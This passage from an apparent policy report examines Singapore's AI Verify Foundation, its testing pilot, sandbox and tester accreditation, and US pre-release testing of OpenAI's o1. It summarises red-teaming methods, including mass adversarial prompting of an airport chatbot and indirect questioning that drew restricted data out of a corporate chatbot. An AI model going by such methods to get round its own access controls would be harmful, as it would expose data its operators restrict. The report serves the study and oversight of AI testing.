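Small errors also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. The final result may show that something went wrong, but the tester needs the log to find out where. Teo made a similar case in *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* for testing the "in-between steps", particularly when several agents work together.

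This approach depends on good records. A deployer can log the tools its agent calls and the files it opens, but may see little of the reasoning inside a model rented from another company. Testing agents thoroughly could therefore require more cooperation from model suppliers than testing chatbots does.

### Who shaped the tools

The companies that helped design these tools are a more varied group than those with votes on the governing committee. The AI Verify Foundation lists AWS, Google, Meta, Microsoft, two banks, an airline, and the technology company NCS together with Singapore's Land Transport Authority among those consulted on the first version of AI Verify. Moonshot had seven design partners and contributors, none of which has a vote: the hospital group Thomson Medical, GovTech, the software company DataRobot, the telecoms company Singtel, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence,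 Alibaba's research arm Damo Academy, and MLCommons.

More than 60 companies commented on the first Starter Kit in a public consultation, and IMDA thanks 66 companies and other organisations by name, including Changi General Hospital and the French AI developer Mistral. Of the eight companies with votes, only IBM, Resaro and Salesforce are on that list, though others may have commented without being named. For the agents kit, Chee reported, IMDA consulted more than 20 deployers and testers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also took part.

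Members also contribute through less formal contact. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing agentic AI systems in the real world* describes a meeting at IMDA where more than 100 people heard speakers from IBM and the bank OCBC, among others. IMDA's Wan Sie Lee told them that such exchanges provided "critical inputs" for its policy work, including the Starter Kit. A general member like OCBC can therefore influence the guidance without a vote, but it can't insist that its suggestions be adopted.

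Outsiders can see one change to the first kit. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, which gives instructions for an earlier version, covers only four risks and omits bias in decision-making, which IMDA had added by January 2026. If companies had controlled the drafting for their own benefit, they would more likely have had a risk removed. The addition doesn't prove independence, though, because the contributors included testing firms that could sell the extra work, and the list of contributors doesn't show who requested which changes.

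Outside standards also shaped the tools. The Foundation worked with MLCommons on safety benchmarks, and Moonshot offered an early version of them before adopting the finished version. In 2023, Singapore and NIST published a "crosswalk", a table that matches the requirements of AI Verify to those of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework so that a company can reuse its work. The AI Verify Foundation's *News* records a second crosswalk in 2025, between an expanded AI Verify framework and NIST's guidance on generative AI. Neither crosswalk means that NIST has checked a company's results or approved its product.

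Singapore's tools also influence international standards. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. The proposed standard builds on the AI Verify toolkit and the first Starter Kit. A company's comment on a voluntary Singaporean guide could therefore affect buyers and regulators in countries where nobody consulted the public about it.

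### Who writes the code

The public record of the code suggests that government staff do much of the programming. Exceeds AI, a service that summarises developers' work, profiles an AI Verify programmer whose account name begins with "imda". Between October 2024 and August 2025 this person worked on central parts of the toolkit, including data storage, automated checks and security. Exceeds AI credits another "imda" account with the tools for uploading data and designing reports, and an account beginning with "aivf" with editing the instructions for both AI Verify and Moonshot.

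Three accounts are a small sample, and the names only suggest who employs these people. Companies also contribute. In 2024, the AI company H2O.ai agreed to supply benchmarks and code for Moonshot, according to *H2O.ai collaborates with the AI Verify Foundation*. But if the pattern holds, the companies matter more for their benchmarks, test cases and advice than for their programming, and a member that left in protest would do little damage to the software itself.

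Outside interest in the code looks modest. The AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* (2023), the program's original code repository, had 308 stars (bookmarks from other users) and 59 forks (copies that others can modify) in early February 2026, when the Foundation had more than 200 members. Developers were still updating the code, most recently on 3 February, but it remained a trial version. It had only two open issues (public reports of bugs or requests for changes), perhaps because the software worked well or because few people used it enough to report problems.

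IMDA describes the newer version, which has its own repository, as ready for general use, and asks anyone who wants to contribute to email the support team. Many open-source projects discuss proposed changes in public, where outsiders can see which ones the maintainers rejected and why. If companies make their suggestions by email, outsiders will see only the ones that end up in the code.

### What open source makes visible

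Both programs are open source under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides a check on the companies involved. If a member persuaded the Foundation to adopt a scoring rule that favoured its own product, a competitor or an academic could find the rule and rerun the test without it.

However, users don't have to publish their results. A company could run Moonshot on ten versions of a chatbot and publicise only the best score. It could also loosen a scoring rule in its own copy, and the licence would require a notice on the changed files only if the company distributed the software.

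Publishing a test in full can also weaken it, because developers can train their models on the questions. This may be why some benchmarks on IMDA's list are less open than Moonshot. Lakera provides its benchmark on request, and MLCommons published results from an early version of its jailbreak benchmark without releasing the test.

The code also cannot show what the Foundation decided not to build. If the governing committee advised against a benchmark before anyone started work on it, the repository would contain no record of the idea.

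### Dangerous capabilities

The Foundation's tools are not designed to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Moonshot can connect directly to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a user can test a model without an application around it. But its safety benchmarks mostly measure how a model responds to harmful requests. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon passes, even if it has the knowledge and would reveal it once someone bypassed its safeguards. Specialists who test for dangerous capabilities try to find out how much a model could do, often with some safeguards switched off.

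The AI Verify Foundation has paid some attention to these risks. Its *Resource Library* includes a draft catalogue of LLM tests, which recommends a minimum set of safety tests for developers to run before releasing a model. "Extreme risks" are one of the catalogue's five categories, but none of the five categories in the first Starter Kit is equivalent. The Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains that it focuses on applications because much existing work concentrates on the safety of the underlying models.

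That is a sensible division of labour while other institutes test the models. It also means Google, the one leading frontier developer with a vote, helps guide tools that are unlikely to produce the findings such a developer would fear most. The agents kit comes closest, since its tests could show that an agent had broken into a system or exceeded its permissions. But they test an agent in the setting where a deployer plans to use it, and a model can have dangerous abilities that never appear there.

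## The pilot and sandbox for testing companies' AI applications

From February to May 2025, the Foundation and IMDA ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which specialist firms tested AI applications that other organisations had built or were using. The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a permanent version of the scheme, followed in July. In both schemes, the Foundation and IMDA introduced the companies to each other and collected lessons, while the companies did the testing and kept the test scores.

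### How the pilot worked

Seventeen deployers and 16 testing firms took part in the pilot. It covered ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). About half of the organisations came from Singapore, and the rest came from Europe, North America, Hong Kong and Taiwan.

Some deployers and testers joined in pairs, and the Foundation matched the rest. Every application had to use a large language model or a similar model that also handles images or sound, and had to be in use or being prepared for use. Organisations could not test applications they had built or deployed. Nine applications were in full use, seven were on limited release and one was still in testing. Twelve were for staff and five were for the public.

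Several Foundation members took part in the pilot. PwC tested applications for UOB and Standard Chartered, and all three were general members. Resaro, which now has a vote on the governing committee, tested for the drug company MSD and for Tookitaki, which makes software to detect money laundering. GovInsider reported at the launch that the digital ministry wanted the pilot to help the market for independent AI testing grow in Singapore and abroad.

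The Foundation did not say in its report who paid the testers. A later brochure, the Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), mentions testers who may have worked "for free in the pilot or sandbox", so at least some were probably unpaid. Many pairs spent a combined 50 to 100 hours on the work. A firm that tests for free in the hope of a contract has a reason to be tactful about its findings, but it also needs to find enough to show that its services are worth buying.

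### A hospital's medical summaries

Changi General Hospital had built an application that read reports on patients' colonoscopies and tissue samples. It picked out eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps (growths in the bowel), and used American clinical guidelines to recommend when the patient should have another examination. The hospital hoped to use it widely without staff checking every summary, so it wanted to know whether the summaries were accurate and whether it could trust an automated score to catch mistakes.

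The hospital had been using a general score for summary quality. Such a score may weight every fact equally, but a summary with the wrong number of polyps could be useless even if the rest is good. The hospital's tester, the consultancy SoftServe, checked the facts and the recommendation separately. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), SoftServe used about 100 anonymised reports for which the hospital and its specialists had prepared the correct answers. It also turned the guidelines into a short program that could work out the correct recommendation for a given set of facts.

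The scores are confidential, but SoftServe shared some findings. Sometimes the application got a fact wrong and still made the right recommendation. This can happen when a patient needs an early examination for two reasons, such as the number of polyps and the size of the largest, because a mistake about one doesn't change the advice. If SoftServe had tested only the recommendations, it would have missed these errors, which could lead to the wrong advice for other patients. SoftServe also found that extracting the facts one at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting them all at once.

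A hundred reports is a small sample for testing a medical tool. Even if the application had made no mistakes in 100 reports, its true error rate could have been as high as 3%, since an application with that error rate has about a 5% chance of processing 100 reports without a mistake (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 1,000 reports without a mistake, that upper limit would be 0.3%. SoftServe itself suggested 1,000 examples for measuring real-world accuracy.

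The test took about 30 hours of the two organisations' time. SoftServe suggested that the application give a confidence score for each fact and quote the passage it came from. The hospital changed its prompt slightly to make the output easier to test, but the case study doesn't mention any other changes. The hospital presumably found the pilot useful, since it later used the sandbox to test a second application, a chatbot that gives doctors clinical guidance.

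### Changi Airport's chatbot

AskMax, the airport's public chatbot, answers questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. PRISM Eval, a Paris firm and one of the chatbot's two testers, sent it about 27,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies in six categories, including hate, contraband and disinformation. A language model scored each reply from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and PRISM Eval counted a score of 3 or more as a failure of the chatbot's safeguards.

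PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps it needed to get a harmful reply. There is no accepted standard for how many steps a public chatbot should withstand, so the airport had to judge the figure against its own expectations. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with general-purpose models, but these lack AskMax's filters and store of airport information.

Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, focused on everyday use. It simulated about 100 conversations on each topic and used automated judges to look for false statements, toxic language and unnecessary refusals. Counting unnecessary refusals is important because a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect result in PRISM Eval's test. To find false statements, a judge split each reply into claims and checked each one against the airport's own information. Guardrails AI needed three or four rounds of adjustment to align the judges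 with the airport's criteria, and its staff then reviewed a sample of the replies.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) outlines a baseline test, a round of improvements and a follow-up test, but it contains no scores and doesn't identify the improvements. In Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025), Joe Chiu, a vice president at the airport, praised the firm's risk report for "highlighting areas that need further improvements". Passengers can tell from this that AskMax had weaknesses, but not what they were or whether the airport fixed them.

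### What other deployers published

Unique, a Foundation member whose software helps bank staff research investments, was more open about what it changed. Unique's *AI Verify Foundation* describes a test with about 200 samples. Unique supplied half of them, and its tester, QuantPi, made the other half by altering samples, for example by adding typing errors. The test showed how much the assistant's answers depended on finding the right documents, so Unique adjusted the search function and the prompts. Unique published no scores, and it withheld some details of how the system works from QuantPi to protect its intellectual property.

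The AI Verify Foundation's case study *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025) includes a chart of results but describes it as a "disguised illustration", so readers can't use it to judge how safe the chatbot is. The chatbot's developer, Fourtitude, was worried that a model trained abroad might offend religious or racial sensitivities in Malaysia. It supplied 68 test prompts, and its tester, AIDX Tech, applied ten attack methods to them to produce another 680.

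### What the Foundation learned

Accuracy was a priority in at least 15 of the 17 cases. A general benchmark can't measure whether a chatbot interprets a particular bank's rules correctly, so testers seldom used ready-made benchmarks except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Most tests used only a few hundred cases, partly because the participants had spent so much time deciding what to test and how.

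The AI Verify Foundation concluded that testing needs human experts at every stage, to decide which risks matter, choose the measures, prepare correct answers, check the automated judges and interpret the results. Most testers used a language model as a judge, and most also used human reviewers, often to check the model's verdicts. Shameek Kundu, then the Foundation's executive director, told The Straits Times that the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust". PwC warned that a judge from the same model family as the application might be biased, although it had not seen this happen.

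Resaro's later sandbox test of LawNet AI, which answers lawyers' questions for the Singapore Academy of Law, shows why. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* explains that a newer judgment can supersede an older one, and that a small change in the wording of a question can change the correct answer. An automated test that did not account for these points would miss mistakes that a lawyer would spot immediately.

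These experts often work for the deployer, which makes the tests less independent than they look. At Changi General Hospital, SoftServe ran the test, but the hospital's own team helped decide what counted as a correct answer. SoftServe also planned to check those answers for internal contradictions but didn't do so during the pilot. Testers would find it hard to avoid relying on the deployer's staff, who know the application and its users best. But a second specialist from another hospital could have checked a sample of the answers.

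Officials who rely on companies' expertise can also pick up their errors, and this probably happened at least once through the pilot. The first Starter Kit estimated that detecting rare failures takes 10,000 prompts, which is far too low. The same estimate had appeared about seven months earlier in the pilot report, in a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of Guardrails AI. IMDA probably got it from him, although both could have taken it from another source. The error is unlikely to be self-serving, since it understates how much testing is needed and Guardrails AI sells testing.

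### How the sandbox works

The AI Verify Foundation's sandbox, which opened on 7 July 2025, offers guidance, introductions and publicity. It doesn't relax any rules, although regulators often use the word "sandbox" for a scheme that relaxes certain rules during a trial. According to the Foundation, the sandbox doesn't provide regulatory approval or a software environment for the tests either.

A deployer applies to the sandbox, and the AI Verify Foundation introduces it to possible testers if its AI application is suitable. The deployer and tester negotiate their own terms, then have three months to finish the tests and write a case study, which the Foundation publishes. As in the pilot, the application must be in use or intended for use. IMDA and the Foundation must also be able to learn something new from the testing. In July 2025 they were looking for agents, tests for data leakage, industries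 that the pilot had not covered, and more automated or larger-scale testing.

Participants don't have to follow the Starter Kit or use Moonshot, but IMDA and the Foundation ask them to explain which parts of the kit were irrelevant and why they chose other tools. These explanations are probably the most useful thing IMDA gets from the sandbox, because they show where the official guidance doesn't fit real products. The lessons may also reach other countries. Rajah & Tann Asia, a network of law firms, lists the sandbox among the IMDA work that a new AI testing standard builds on.

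IMDA and the Foundation charge nothing for their help, but testers may charge deployers. According to the July 2025 brochure, the two bodies were "working towards" giving deployers money to cover part of these fees. The Foundation uses the same words in its more recent FAQ, without giving an amount or naming any recipients.

Testing in Singapore is one of the criteria for this funding but not a condition for joining the sandbox. A company could have its application tested in Paris and still take part, though it might have to pay the full fee. The criterion makes sense as a way to build up a local testing industry, which is part of IMDA's job, but it does little for safety because a tester can send prompts to a chatbot from anywhere.

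By May 2026, the AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) listed 13 sandbox cases alongside the 17 from the pilot. The new deployers included the recruitment site Jobstreet, the technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank, and ST Engineering, which has a platform for detecting misinformation. Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS had taken part in the pilot. Eight firms did the testing, and three of them, Knovel Engineering, AIDX Tech and Vulcan, handled eight of the 13 cases. If this continues, a few small firms will strongly influence what IMDA learns about testing.

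### A chatbot whose failures are public

City Developments, a listed Singapore property group, has an internal chatbot that answers managers' questions about its homes, offices, hotels and finances. Each user should see only the areas their job covers. Knovel Engineering tested the chatbot in about 1,000 interactions, using seven accounts and covering four areas of the business. The AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* reports the faults Knovel found.

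The chatbot generally refused direct requests for restricted information, but an indirect request after a few ordinary questions could get it to reveal some. It also sometimes answered "unknown" when the figure was in the company's data. Knovel reported that the chatbot gave inconsistent numbers as well, but its published example is weak. The chatbot gave the average time left on a property's leases as 0.02 years in one answer and 0.0177 in another, and 0.0177 rounds to 0.02.

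City Developments made changes and Knovel tested the chatbot again. The changes had closed the gap in access control and made the figures consistent, but the chatbot would no longer explain how it had reached its answers because the new restrictions were too broad. Knovel would have missed this side effect if it had retested only the original faults.

The work took Knovel about 240 hours and City Developments about 50, roughly ten times as long as the hospital's test in the pilot. Even this unusually open case study doesn't include failure rates or record whether the company fixed the new fault before launching the chatbot.

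### Who sees the results

City Developments didn't have to publish any of this. Under the sandbox's rules, the results are confidential to the deployer and the tester. IMDA, the Foundation or another regulator can see them only if the deployer or tester explicitly asks to share them and that body agrees. The wording seems to let a tester ask without the deployer's consent, but a non-disclosure agreement, such as the one between Unique and QuantPi, would presumably prevent that. IMDA and the Foundation didn't ask to see the pilot's results either.

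Participants must publish what the AI Verify Foundation calls "limited details (not actual test results)" in their case studies. These include the risks they considered, the tests they ran, how they told a good result from a bad one, the difficulties they met and the effort involved. They don't have to say whether their own results were good or bad.

Most deployers allow the Foundation to use their names. Four of the compendium's 30 cases identify the deployer only by a description, such as "Multinational Insurer" or "Retailer". So the public can usually find out which company had its application tested, but not how well the application did.

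Singapore's other regulators can take part in the sandbox, at least as observers, and may use what they learn when they write their own testing requirements. Participants can choose to exclude them. IMDA, itself a regulator, is always involved as an organiser but has no automatic right to the results.

The Foundation also does not expect regulators who join to provide regulatory certainty, meaning an assurance that an application complies with the rules. A bank that invited the central bank would therefore show its product's weaknesses to its own regulator without getting approval in return. It might gain some goodwill and a chance to influence future requirements. But a bank with a troubled application would have good reason not to invite the regulator, so regulators are most likely to see the applications that companies worry about least.

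### Should the results stay confidential?

Many companies would probably decline to take part if they had to publish their results. The scheme is voluntary, and a bank gains little from telling its customers that an outside firm got its chatbot to break the rules. The scheme has never required publication, so nobody knows how many would refuse. But four deployers preferred not to be named even though they could keep their results secret.

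Confidentiality can also make the tests better, because a company that had to publish its score would be tempted to choose easy questions and show the tester as little of the system as possible. Some testers in the pilot also worried about revealing too much of their methods. If a company published a security hole before repairing it, attackers could use it. Published scores could also mislead the public, because different testers use different measures and, as the airport found, there may be no agreed pass mark.

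On the other hand, the public learns general lessons about testing without learning which products failed. This matters less for an internal tool such as the one at City Developments, because a mistake would mostly harm the company itself. But one of the sandbox's applications, described in the AI Verify Foundation's *Chatbot for Children and Youths*, offers young people early emotional support. A parent deciding whether a child should use it needs to know how it performed, which general advice about test design doesn't show.

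Participation can also look like an endorsement. The Foundation offers deployers an "opportunity to showcase your effort", and the published rules don't require an application to pass its tests, or its owner to fix any faults, before the case study appears. A customer who sees the product on a government-owned body's website may well assume that it passed and that its owner fixed any faults.

IMDA also learns less from these cases, which it uses to improve its guidance, because it doesn't normally see the results. If a deployer reports that a test worked well, IMDA can't easily check whether the test found serious faults or was too easy. It also can't compare what different testers found.

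Companies could disclose more without revealing their secrets. The Foundation could ask every pair whether the tester found a serious fault and whether the deployer fixed it, then publish the totals without names. For applications that the public uses, it could also require a short account of serious faults after the deployer had fixed them. City Developments published such an account voluntarily, but a company with worse results, or with customers using its chatbot, might have been less willing.

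## Accrediting testing firms, some of them members

The sandbox introduces deployers to testing firms, but a hospital or retailer that has never bought an AI test can't easily tell a good firm from a bad one. *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*, by Md Nur, quotes Josephine Teo saying that deployers ask, "who can I trust as a tester?" Teo announced the Foundation's response, the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, in May 2026, and the Foundation launched it on 14 October, the same day IMDA released its agents kit.

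Chee reported that the first batch of accredited firms consists of Resaro, PwC Singapore, Vulcan, Knovel Engineering and AIDX Tech. Resaro has a vote on the Foundation's governing committee and PwC Singapore is a general member, so the Foundation is judging some of its own members.

### What the Foundation checks

The programme is for companies that test generative AI applications as a service. Selling testing software isn't enough. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out five things that it assesses:

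- **Technical competence:** the firm lists the tests it can carry out, and the Foundation checks these claims against guidelines such as the first Starter Kit.
- **Good standing:** the firm needs a relevant track record and "a commitment of business activity in Singapore".
- **Finances:** the firm must be financially sustainable.
- **Operations:** it must be ready to do the work and have the capacity for it.
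- **Business scope:** what the firm says it does must match what it can do.

A firm first talks briefly with the Foundation or fills in a questionnaire, then submits an application with supporting evidence. The Foundation charges no fees, to keep the barrier low for capable firms. Accreditation lasts 12 months. To renew it, a firm must apply again and meet the criteria in force at that time.

The technical check is the most useful to a buyer. The financial and operational checks protect buyers from a tester going out of business halfway through a contract, but they also favour established firms over new ones that may be just as skilled. The required commitment to Singapore is mostly industrial policy. The Foundation doesn't specify whether it means an office, local staff or some customers, but a foreign firm would have to make one to qualify, however good its tests were.

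Accreditation shows that a firm can test for certain risks within a documented scope, but the Foundation says it is "not a guarantee or certification" that the AI systems the firm tests are safe. It doesn't cover newly emerging risks, differences in how a customer deploys a system, or problems that arise when the system connects to someone else's software. The Foundation also excludes audits of a company's processes, later changes and continuous monitoring. The buyer remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

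IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said at the launch that accredited firms cannot necessarily test every type of AI system, AsiaOne reported. A firm that is good at provoking a shopping chatbot into offensive replies may not know how to check a hospital AI system's drug recommendations. Buyers therefore need to know which types of system each firm can test, but the press reports of the launch didn't include this information.

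Accreditation also does not settle what counts as a good result. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), a case study from the pilot, reports that one difficulty was interpreting the attack success rate without comparable figures for other systems.

### Which of the five are members

At least four of the five firms are members of the AI Verify Foundation: Resaro, PwC Singapore, Knovel and Vulcan. Statements from Knovel and Vulcan appear among those of the foundation's general members. Knovel lists "influencing global standards" among its aims in joining.

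AIDX is probably a member too. One general member, not named in its own statement, is developing "an all-in-one AI model and data diagnosis solution". A poster by AIDX (2024) advertises products called ModelDX and DataDX. The statements are in roughly alphabetical order, and this one is between Aicadium's and AIGP Health's, where AIDX would belong.

All five firms had also tested applications in the pilot or the sandbox. The Foundation therefore had some experience of how the firms worked, though it didn't normally see their results.

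### Where the interests conflict

Nothing public suggests that any of the five got accreditation it didn't deserve. But a conflict of interest exists when someone who influences a decision also stands to gain from it, whether or not they act on that interest.

The Foundation sets the criteria, using IMDA's guidance as the technical standard, and companies advised on both. Resaro was a named contributor to the first Starter Kit, so it commented on a document that the Foundation may later have used to judge it. Before the launch, the Foundation consulted industry on the scope of the assessment while inviting firms to register their interest in applying. At the launch, it thanked "industry partners for their feedback in shaping" the programme, without naming them. At least one was probably an applicant, since testing firms know most about the subject.

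The governing committee's role in accreditation is unclear. The AI Verify Foundation's charter doesn't list accreditation among the committee's tasks. But the committee advises on strategy, which could easily include how strict the programme should be or which kinds of testing it should cover next. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it has discussed any of this.

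The Foundation promises applicants an "independent accreditation process" but doesn't say who carries it out. Two GrabJobs advertisements may offer a clue. *AI Testing Accreditation Manager* comes from a recruitment agency acting for an unnamed employer, and *AI Testing & Assurance Manager (Public Sector)* is for an unnamed public body. The duties closely match the Foundation's programme, including the annual renewals. In both jobs, a single manager would assess the applicants, write the rubrics for assessing them, and consult testing firms about how the standards should develop.

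That would be a lot of discretion for one person, who would also be in regular contact with the firms. But the first advertisement refers to "accreditation recommendations", which suggests that somebody else may make the final decision. Neither advertisement shows who assessed the first five firms.

The charter doesn't require members to withdraw from decisions that concern them. If the committee discussed whether firms should provide more evidence at renewal, Resaro's representative could speak and vote. Resaro has only one vote of nine, but the other members might well defer to the only specialist testing firm on the committee. The membership agreements or an internal policy could contain a rule on conflicts of interest, but neither is public.

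Like Resaro, the seven technology suppliers on the committee are voting members with something at stake. Accredited firms may test the suppliers' products, and undemanding testers would be easier to satisfy. A rule that required only testing firms to withdraw would not address this second conflict.

### What an accredited firm gains

The most immediate benefit of accreditation is new business. The Foundation offers accredited firms "curated opportunities and introductions to organisations seeking accredited AI assurance testers". For a small firm, an introduction from a government-owned body could be worth far more than a certificate. The Foundation hasn't explained how it will choose which firm to introduce to which customer. If the proposed subsidy for deployers' testing fees goes ahead and covers only accredited testers, accreditation would also give firms access to publicly subsidised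 work. There is no published rule on whether the subsidy would be limited in this way.

Accredited firms can also "contribute to the development of standards and best practices". This is a sensible use of their experience, but they may help to write the requirements that their future competitors have to meet. They would have reason to want easy renewals for themselves and stricter requirements for newcomers, such as a longer track record. Stigler thought that industries seek favours from the state, including barriers against new rivals.

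Some features of the programme reduce this danger. Applications are free, firms have to requalify every year, and at the launch Ng encouraged more experienced testing firms to apply. Firms can also sell AI tests in Singapore without accreditation. The danger would grow if regulators or large customers began to insist on accredited testers, because a firm the Foundation rejected would then lose much of its market.

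### How the arrangement compares with ISO/IEC 17011

ISO/IEC 17011 is the international standard for accreditation bodies, the organisations that check whether laboratories, inspectors and certifiers are competent. National accreditation bodies follow it, which helps firms accredited in one country gain recognition in others. The Foundation doesn't claim to follow it, and a voluntary programme doesn't have to. The standard is still a useful comparison because it addresses the same problem of experts judging other experts in a small field.

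| Requirement in ISO/IEC 17011 (2017 edition) | What is public about the Foundation's programme |
|---|---|
| Access to accreditation must not depend on belonging to an association | Membership is not among the criteria |
| The people who decide must be different from those who assessed the applicant | The Foundation has not said who does either |
| The body must identify and manage risks to its impartiality, including those from its relationships | No published policy |
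| Interested parties must have a balanced say in safeguarding impartiality, with none predominating | No published arrangement, and technology suppliers hold most votes on the governing committee |
| The body must not provide consultancy that would compromise its impartiality | The Foundation gives testers free tools and guidance and introduces them to customers, but does not appear to sell them advice |

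On the published evidence, the programme clearly meets the first requirement. It may also meet those in the next three rows, since the Foundation could have a conflicts policy or a separate decision panel that it hasn't described. But an applicant that lost out to a premier member couldn't currently find this out from the Foundation's website.

Britain's national accreditation body, UKAS, is also less involved in writing the standards it applies. PECB, a training and certification company, says UKAS assesses firms against national and international standards but is not a "standards-defining body". In Singapore, IMDA writes the testing guides and its subsidiary accredits firms against them. IMDA can therefore update the programme quickly when the technology changes, but a firm that thinks the guide is wrong has to complain to the organisation that wrote it and owns the accreditor.

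UKAS checks impartiality as well as technical competence, whereas none of the Foundation's five criteria mentions a tester's independence from its customers. A partnership reported by TechNode Global shows why independence needs a definition. Temus, a Temasek company that designs and manages AI projects for clients, chose Resaro as the "independent, third-party" evaluator of AI solutions. Temus's managing director for AI said the idea was to build trust into development rather than audit the AI afterwards. Early testing catches faults when they are cheap to fix, but a tester that gets work through the company building the system has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with it. Some testers also sell remedies, so they could profit from finding faults. The AIDX poster, for example, offered "model repair" and consulting alongside testing reports. Neither arrangement is improper, but a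 buyer would want to know about it.

The Singapore Accreditation Council, a conventional accreditation body, already works on AI. In February 2025 it opened a scheme based on the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI (*Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025). That scheme covers management systems, while the Foundation's covers technical tests and excludes process audits. The two can coexist, and the Foundation could draw on the Council's experience in keeping assessors separate from applicants.

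### Why some overlap is unavoidable

Few firms can do this work. *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), published by Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), quotes the Foundation as saying that technical testing services "remain in short supply". If the Foundation had refused advice from potential applicants, it would have had to write the criteria without most of the people who understood them. UKAS is also working with outside partners as it develops its accreditation for firms that certify AI management systems.

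The overlap between members and accredited firms is weak evidence of favouritism. Md Nur named seven firms that had shown early interest by May: the five that the Foundation later accredited, plus Advai and EY, which are also general members. If AIDX is a member, all seven are, so any firms the Foundation chose from that group would have been members. Advai and EY may not have applied yet, or their applications may still be under review.

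The numbers of members and non-members that applied, and how many of each the Foundation accredited, would be more informative. Even then, members may have a higher pass rate because they are better prepared. If the Foundation rejected a non-member with a strong record but accredited a weaker member, that would be real evidence of a problem, but nobody outside the Foundation can currently look for such a case.

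The shortage of experts explains why the Foundation asks testing firms for advice, but not why a firm should take part in a decision about itself. An expert can advise on the criteria and then withdraw from the decision, which is common practice elsewhere. The *Governance Charter* of the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies and human rights groups, lets an alternate vote when a conflict of interest prevents a board member from voting. The Matrix.org Foundation, which looks after an open standard for messaging, also has representatives of corporate members on its board. Its *Governing Board Terms of Reference* (2025) singles out conflicts of interest as a matter on which board members must follow that foundation's rules.

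### Safeguards that would help

The simplest first step would be a rule requiring committee members to declare their interests and stay out of discussions about their own accreditation, a direct competitor's, or criteria they would soon have to meet. Adding the rule to the charter would take six of the nine votes, but the Foundation could probably adopt it as a policy for the accreditation programme instead.

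The final decision should also belong to people who neither assessed the applicant nor compete with it. A small panel from IMDA, the Accreditation Council, a university and a hospital could make that decision without being expert in every testing method, as long as the assessor's report explained the evidence. A firm that failed should be able to appeal to people outside the panel.

The Foundation could reduce the assessor's discretion by setting a practical exam. For example, it could build a chatbot with 20 hidden faults, let every applicant test it for the same number of hours, and count the faults each one found and the false alarms it raised. Firms would specialise in different risks, so the Foundation would need several exams. It would also have to replace the faults regularly because applicants would learn about them from earlier ones. But a premier member and an unknown start-up would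 face the same test, so it would be hard to attribute a good score to connections.

Publishing more information would be easier than any of these measures. The Foundation could list each accredited firm's scope, the companies it consulted on the criteria, and the number of applications it accepted and refused, without naming the firms that failed. It could also show customers every accredited firm with the relevant scope instead of picking one to introduce. Roy Choudhury (2026) reports in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* that the Foundation wanted to hold testers to a "meaningful and practical bar". Resaro and the other four firms will have to meet that standard again when the first renewals fall due in October 2027.

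## US agreements with developers and the US consortium

The Foundation gives companies a formal role but seldom deals with unreleased models. The United States uses one arrangement for company membership and another for access to unreleased models. NIST's testing center, now called CAISI, signs individual agreements with the developers whose models it tests. NIST also runs a consortium of about 190 companies, universities and other organisations, most of which have no frontier model.

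### The 2024 memoranda

On 29 August 2024 the center, then the US AI Safety Institute, announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a framework for giving the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to measure capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

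Access after release matters because companies keep changing their models and safeguards, so results from a test in March may not hold for the version people use in June. The announcement doesn't define a "major" new model, though, so a company might decide an update was too small to submit.

The institute could recommend changes but had no power to delay a release. The companies got outside testing from people who could draw on the government's knowledge of weapons and cyber-attacks, which a private tester would struggle to match. The companies could also tell customers and legislators that the government had examined their models.

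NIST linked the planned tests to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the partnerships continued. They were voluntary, so they didn't depend on the order.

### A joint test of OpenAI's o1

The best public example of a test under these agreements is the one that the American and British institutes ran on OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December 2024. The test covered cyber-attacks, biology, and the ability to write software and develop AI. The institutes published their joint report about two weeks after the model came out.

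For the cyber test, the American institute gave o1 40 publicly available security challenges. In each one, the model had to find and exploit a weakness in a practice system. It worked as an agent, running commands and reading the results. It solved 45% of the challenges, while the best of the older comparison models solved 35%. It also solved three cryptography challenges that none of the older models had solved.

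o1 solved 18 challenges and the older model solved 14. A 95% confidence interval for o1's success rate runs from about 30% to 60%, so the test measured the rate only roughly. The comparison with the older model is a little more informative because both attempted the same challenges. According to the report, o1 solved every challenge that any of the older models had solved, so the two differed only on the four that o1 alone solved. If they had been equally good, all four differences would favor o1 about one time in 16. This is some evidence of progress, but it is far from conclusive.

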